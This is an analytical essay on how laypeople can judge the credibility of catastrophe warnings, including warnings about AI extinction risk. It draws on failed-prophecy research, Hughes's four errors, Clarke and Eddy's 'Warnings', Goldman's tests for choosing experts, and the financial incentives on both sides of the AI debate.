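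A speaker's character is also relevant when the speaker asks for trust. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) recounts the troubled history of the community that grew up around Yudkowsky, and says it matters because former members now want the public to trust them on AI. Voters who can't check a technical claim have to decide whose word to take, so they may reasonably ask about this history. But offering the same history as an answer to an argument they could check would be an ad hominem.

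### Counting the resemblance twice

Even when the resemblance is fair evidence, a critic can go wrong by counting it more than once. For example, a critic might start with the class of failed prophecies, get a very low base rate, and then lower the estimate further because people who warn about AI behave like prophets, even though that behaviour was the reason for putting their warnings in the class.

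In the running example, 60 of the 870 groups with the trait are right, so a forecaster who uses that class starts at 7 percent. Multiplying the odds by 2/3 again for the trait would wrongly lower this to 4.7 percent. Every group in the class has the trait, whether its claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio within the class is 1. The forecaster can start from all groups and adjust for the trait, or start from the groups that have it and make no further adjustment for it.

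The error is larger with a more extreme class. With 100 failures and no successes, taw's class of beliefs in a new world would give the next such belief about a 1 percent chance. A critic who then applied a ratio of 1 to 11 for seeming like a cult would get less than 0.1 percent, even though the only evidence was the resemblance already used to define the class.

Several moderate discounts can have the same effect. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) describes estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe the year before. Working through the argument gave a number that seemed far too high, so Robins applied several "Bayes factors" (likelihood ratios) for biases and other things the model left out, and ended at 3.38 percent. Robins now considers that method completely wrong and says it lowered the estimate more than tenfold. Four discounts that each halve the odds reduce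 them by a factor of 16, but if all four express the same suspicion, that people like this are usually wrong, only one should count.

Someone convinced by the argument for danger can make the opposite mistake and become too confident on learning that eminent researchers agree. If the researchers believe it because of the same argument, and that person has judged the argument competently, their agreement adds little. It adds more if the researchers have seen evidence that the person hasn't, or if the person was never able to judge the argument.

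## Which features of a movement separate true warnings from false ones

A trait counts against a warning only if it is more common among people who were wrong than among those who were right. Researchers have studied both kinds, but nearly always separately. Psychologists and historians of religion have followed groups whose prophecies failed, while two former American officials collected warnings that came true.

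### Groups whose prophecies failed

The best-known study of a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. She said beings from other planets had told her this by guiding her handwriting. The psychologists and several paid observers posed as believers and joined the group to record how it behaved before and after the date.

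Festinger and his colleagues expected a movement's members to keep their belief and recruit harder after a failed prediction if five conditions held. The members had to hold the belief deeply, have done things for it that were hard to undo, and have the company of other believers. The prediction also had to be specific enough to fail, and the members had to recognise that it had failed. Winning converts would then ease the conflict between the belief and the facts, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance.

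The book reports that early on 21 December, Martin received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and that members who had avoided reporters then began telephoning newspapers. Of the eleven people in the Chicago group who faced the failed prediction, the book counts only two who gave up their belief completely.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that the book's main claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. Martin's group had sought recruits for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her chief followers, sent the prophecy to editors in August, and a magazine printed it. In his notes from 18 December, three days before the flood was due, Riecken described "a great deal of proselytizing".

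Riecken also helped cause the scene the book depends on. Martin believed he had a special spiritual rank and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers didn't come, he mocked her first explanation and told Laughead he was struggling to believe. After Laughead urged him to keep his faith, Riecken went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the psychologists and their observers made up a third of the group.

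Festinger's description of the members also changed. The 1956 book says that 33 people attended meetings in Michigan and that only eight of them were heavily committed. A year later, he wrote that the whole group of 25 to 30 people had believed completely.

Kelly has strong evidence about the recruiting and the interference, but his claim that belief died is less secure. The group did break up, and Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. None of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy. But Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, and both he and Martin kept studying messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs had deepened.

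Their remarks fit a pattern that Melton (1985) describes in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, in which believers decide that the event did happen, but invisibly. Members of a movement called the Universal Link expected a cosmic being to reveal himself through "nuclear evolution" by Christmas 1967. When nothing visible happened, some of them said that the world was receiving spiritual energies. Unlike the original prediction, this claim could not be contradicted by any observation.

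Melton thought that failed prophecies tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly (2025) replies in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that scholars have mostly studied the groups that survived, and that even in the published cases the most common outcome is the end of the group. Two of the five groups Melton cited as survivors fell apart immediately. Groups that base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible last longer than those that rely on one leader's revelations.

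This research cannot show which traits separate false prophets from true ones, because every group in it was wrong. It does cast doubt on whether cults usually cling to their beliefs whatever happens, which weakens the common criticism that people who warn about AI will do the same.

### Hughes's four errors

The sociologist James Hughes, writing in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), looked for religious patterns in how people respond to dangers from technology. He found old hopes and fears about the end of the world in Marxism, in predictions of superintelligent machines, and in campaigns to ban new technologies. He named four errors that tend to come with them:

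- excessive optimism
- excessive pessimism
- fatalism, the belief that nothing people do can change the outcome
- messianism, the belief that one person, group or project has a unique part in saving the world

Hughes accepts that a danger can be real even when warnings about it contain these errors. He calls the fear of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis entirely warranted, and he says fear of the end of the world motivated some of the work to fix the year 2000 problem. But he thinks dread of bioterrorism drew American money away from pandemic flu, the more likely threat. He also accepts that two people can agree on the list of errors and still disagree about whether a particular forecast contains one.

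His list is more useful for checking one's own reasoning. He suggests asking whether a forecast ignores what governments and voters could do, since all four errors make collective action seem less important. By that standard, someone who campaigns for a law on AI behaves less like a millenarian than someone who says superintelligence is inevitable. Many people in AI companies say this, whether they expect superintelligence to be wonderful or terrible.

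### People who turned out to be right

*Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, begins with seven disasters that experts foresaw but people in authority failed to prevent. They include the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 and the fraud run by the financier Bernard Madoff, which Harry Markopolos reported to regulators for years. Clarke had warned the White House about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001.

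From these cases Clarke and Eddy drew about two dozen criteria, in four groups:

| What the criteria concern | Examples |
|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before; it sounds outlandish |
| The officials who hear it | Nobody is clearly responsible; the subject is too complex for them |
| The person who gives it | A proven expert who relies on data, feels personally responsible and may be abrasive |
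| The critics | They have a personal or professional stake in the accepted view |

They then applied the criteria to seven living people with unproven warnings, including Yudkowsky on AI.

Some of the criteria, such as unclear responsibility and a complex subject, help to explain why officials ignore a warning, but officials ignore false warnings for the same reasons. Only others, such as expertise and data, could help to show whether a warning is true.

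Even for those traits, seven successes are not enough to show that they separate true warnings from false ones. Clarke and Eddy chose cases in which an expert had been right, so it's no surprise that they found expertise. They would also need to know how often people with the same traits give warnings that fail. Such failures may not be rare. Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst in their book, became famous in 2007 for warning that Citigroup was short of capital. In December 2010, with the same expertise, independence and reliance on data, she predicted 50 to 100 sizable defaults by American cities and counties, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and nothing close to that happened.

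A proper test would collect warnings before anyone knew whether they were true, record the traits of the people who gave them, and later compare those who were right with those who were wrong. Hansen and Tickner's review of supposed false alarms included both true and false warnings, but only four were confirmed false, so it could hardly show a difference in traits.

The nearest thing to such a test comes from ordinary forecasting. Tetlock followed 284 experts on politics and economics for about two decades and published the results in 2005. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big idea, and experts who were in demand with the media tended to do worse. Unlike the other studies, this one compares people who were right with people who were wrong. But the experts were forecasting things like elections and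 economic growth, and a habit that helps with those may not help with an unprecedented danger.

### Goldman's tests for choosing an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), he lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments on each side, including how well each expert answers the other
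2. whether other experts agree
3. what people who assess experts think of them, as shown for example by their qualifications
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Unlike most of Clarke and Eddy's criteria, these apply in the same way to the person who warns and the person who reassures.

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. Someone who knows no astronomy can look up on the day of a predicted eclipse and see whether the astronomer was right. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, but people who warn of it usually make other predictions that can be checked sooner.

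*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religion, uses this test to compare three groups. Evangelical Christians who expect the end soon have a long record of failure. Climate scientists have a good record. Seventeen models from past decades all projected warming, and 10 matched the observed rate. The essay puts AI researchers nearer the evangelicals because they have often promised too much. A British review in 1973 found widespread disappointment with the field, and a Japanese project that cost $850 million ended in 1992 having achieved little.

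The method is sensible, but this evidence about AI stops in the 1990s, and forecasters have more often underestimated progress in recent years. Most of the researchers who promised too much are not the people who now warn of extinction. A record of predicting how fast AI improves, good or bad, is also weak evidence about whether AI will kill people.

### Dates and revisions

A date more precise than the warner's method can support suggests that a warning is false. Failed prophets often name dates, but astronomers do too, and a date is to the warner's credit when the method supports it, because it makes the warning possible to disprove. Martin's method could not support a date, since nothing she knew about floods pointed to a particular day. The lack of a date isn't evidence either way. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura, another of Clarke and Eddy's cases, told Japanese officials that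 a huge tsunami had struck the coast near the Fukushima nuclear plant in 869 and that the plant's safety review had ignored it. He gave no date for the next tsunami, which came two years later.

Most people who warn about AI give a probability over some period. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November gave a "maybe 20%" chance that AI would end normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or war. One ordinary year would be weak evidence against that estimate, but several would be stronger evidence if Shlegeris gave the same estimate each year.

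People who turn out to be right can also get the timing wrong. The economist Dean Baker warned of a bubble in American house prices in 2002, four years before they peaked. Moving a date is therefore weak evidence against a warning. The evidence is stronger if the revised warning can no longer be proved wrong, as with the Universal Link, or if the warner remains just as confident in a method that has just given a wrong answer.

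In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", moved its forecasts a few years later, and in November 2026 it returned to predicting automated AI research in 2027. One would expect people who follow the evidence to revise in both directions, though the changes also show how uncertain the forecasts are. People who offer reassurance have had to revise too. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions about this correctly. LeCun still thinks that language models are a dead end, and he may be right, but that example no longer supports his view.

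### Critics and independent experts

Martin's group welcomed strangers so readily that researchers came to make up a third of it, but it was much less open to people who might have shown that it was wrong, such as hostile reporters. It is more useful to ask whether a movement puts its reasons in a form that opponents can check, and whether it changes anything when they find a mistake. A group that does neither will keep its errors, so being closed to criticism should point toward a false warning. Hughes describes an extreme form of this, in which believers divide the world into friends and enemies and treat members with slightly different views as worse than outsiders.

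Both sides of the dispute about AI include people who pass this test, such as the sceptics and worried forecasters who spent eight weeks in 2023 examining one another's arguments. Companies do worse, whatever they say about the danger, because outsiders can't check claims about systems that only employees can study.

Support from other experts is evidence for a warning, but Goldman shows that the number of experts may matter very little. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a hundred of them are no better evidence than one. If one expert's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3, a second expert who reached the same view independently would raise the combined ratio to 9, while one who copied the first would leave it at 3.

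In 2019 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun calls the idea nonsense. Their qualifications are equally good, so Goldman's third test doesn't favour either side. It does rule out the claim that only outsiders and cranks are worried. That claim was easier to make in 2014, when the best-known warning was a book by Bostrom, a philosopher.

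It is harder to tell how independent the worried experts are. Many of them have read the same few authors, and people at AI companies work and socialise together. But Hinton and Bengio had spent decades in the field before they began to warn the public in 2023, and both said that recent progress had changed their minds. Their warnings are better evidence than the agreement of someone who entered the field because of such warnings.

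### Urgency and odd manners

Moral urgency is common to nearly all warnings of catastrophe. Rayner observes in *Culture and the Credibility of Catastrophe* that prophets of doom have always told people to reform their behaviour, or promised a better society after the disaster, and that modern warnings continue this tradition even when they are presented as scientific. People who believe in a danger feel this urgency whether or not the danger is real, so it barely helps separate true warnings from false ones.

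The remedy a warner proposes can help separate true warnings from false ones. If the only remedy is a reform the warner already wanted, the warning may come from that wish rather than from the evidence. This suspicion is weaker if the evidence forced the warner to give up a cherished plan. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the organisation that became MIRI. Its aim was to build superintelligent AI as soon as possible, but he later concluded that building it would probably kill everyone. He could still be mistaken, but he did not begin with a dislike of the technology.

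Odd manners are more common among early warners of every kind, because it is embarrassing to announce a danger that respectable people think is absurd. Suppose that 1,000 specialists notice signs of some danger, and 50 of them are odd and don't care how they look. While the subject is disreputable, 40 percent of the odd specialists speak up, but only about 1 percent of the others do. About 30 people therefore give early warnings, and 20 of them, or two-thirds, are odd. Once the subject becomes respectable, half of the odd specialists speak up and so do 40 percent of the others. Of these 405 warners, 25 are odd, or about 6 percent.

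None of these numbers depends on whether the danger is real. Imaginary dangers plausibly attract fewer ordinary people from the start, which would make oddness evidence against a warning, but the difference could be small. Markopolos was right about Madoff, yet he wore gloves to avoid leaving fingerprints on documents for New York's attorney general and checked his car for bombs.

People who warn about AI put listeners off by seeming either too calm or too distressed. Wennerberg finds the researchers unnervingly calm, and says Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10 percent in the tone of someone sharing a fun fact. Wennerberg thinks most people who believed that would be out of their minds with fear. The protesters of the group Stop AI, who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, seem sincere but a little mad. A listener who takes calm as a sign of insincerity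 and distress as a sign of instability will discount the warning either way, and so learns nothing from the speaker's manner.

### Who gains from warnings and who gains from reassurance

An expert's claim is not evidence if the expert would make it whether or not it was true. Money and status can lead experts to make such claims, so Goldman's fourth test is to check what each side stands to gain.

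Ball argues that the AI industry benefits from the story of extinction. He says politicians and journalists have few ways to question technologists, and companies have encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, which makes the danger seem a result of their genius. Ball was dismayed that so many reports on Coxon and Hubinger assumed the people who make AI must know best. He thinks the way to answer them is to challenge how they frame the subject, more than to dispute their probabilities.

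Grba (2025) makes a similar case about research in *Insidious Imaginaries*. He says that the study of existential risk grew with the tech sector's money, and that business-friendly institutes help the industry spread speculation about AI. If so, some of the support for the warning is less independent than it looks.

These are fair reasons to give less weight to a company's own statements about how powerful and dangerous its products are. But they don't explain where the warning came from. People were giving it before these companies existed, and OpenAI's founders named the danger as one of their reasons for starting the company. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. A warning can still bring fame to someone who resigns, and Wennerberg suspects that some people enjoy imagining themselves as heroes in a war against machines, but people can also become famous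 by calling the experts hysterical.

The financial reasons to reassure people are at least as strong as the reasons to alarm them. Strict rules would cost AI companies and their investors a great deal. In August 2025, investors and executives, including a founder of OpenAI, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose such rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. It would be strange for part of the industry to spend so much opposing laws that talk of extinction encourages if that talk were only advertising. LeCun has also had a financial stake in the question, since he worked for Meta until late 2025 and then started a company to build a different kind of AI.

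Companies can also use money to discourage criticism. Until 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose their shares unless they promised never to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth, and OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public. Agreements like this discourage worried employees from speaking, so the silence of other employees is weak evidence that they feel safe. Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but a sincere warning can still be false, as when Laughead lost his job at a university for promoting Martin's prediction of a flood that never came.
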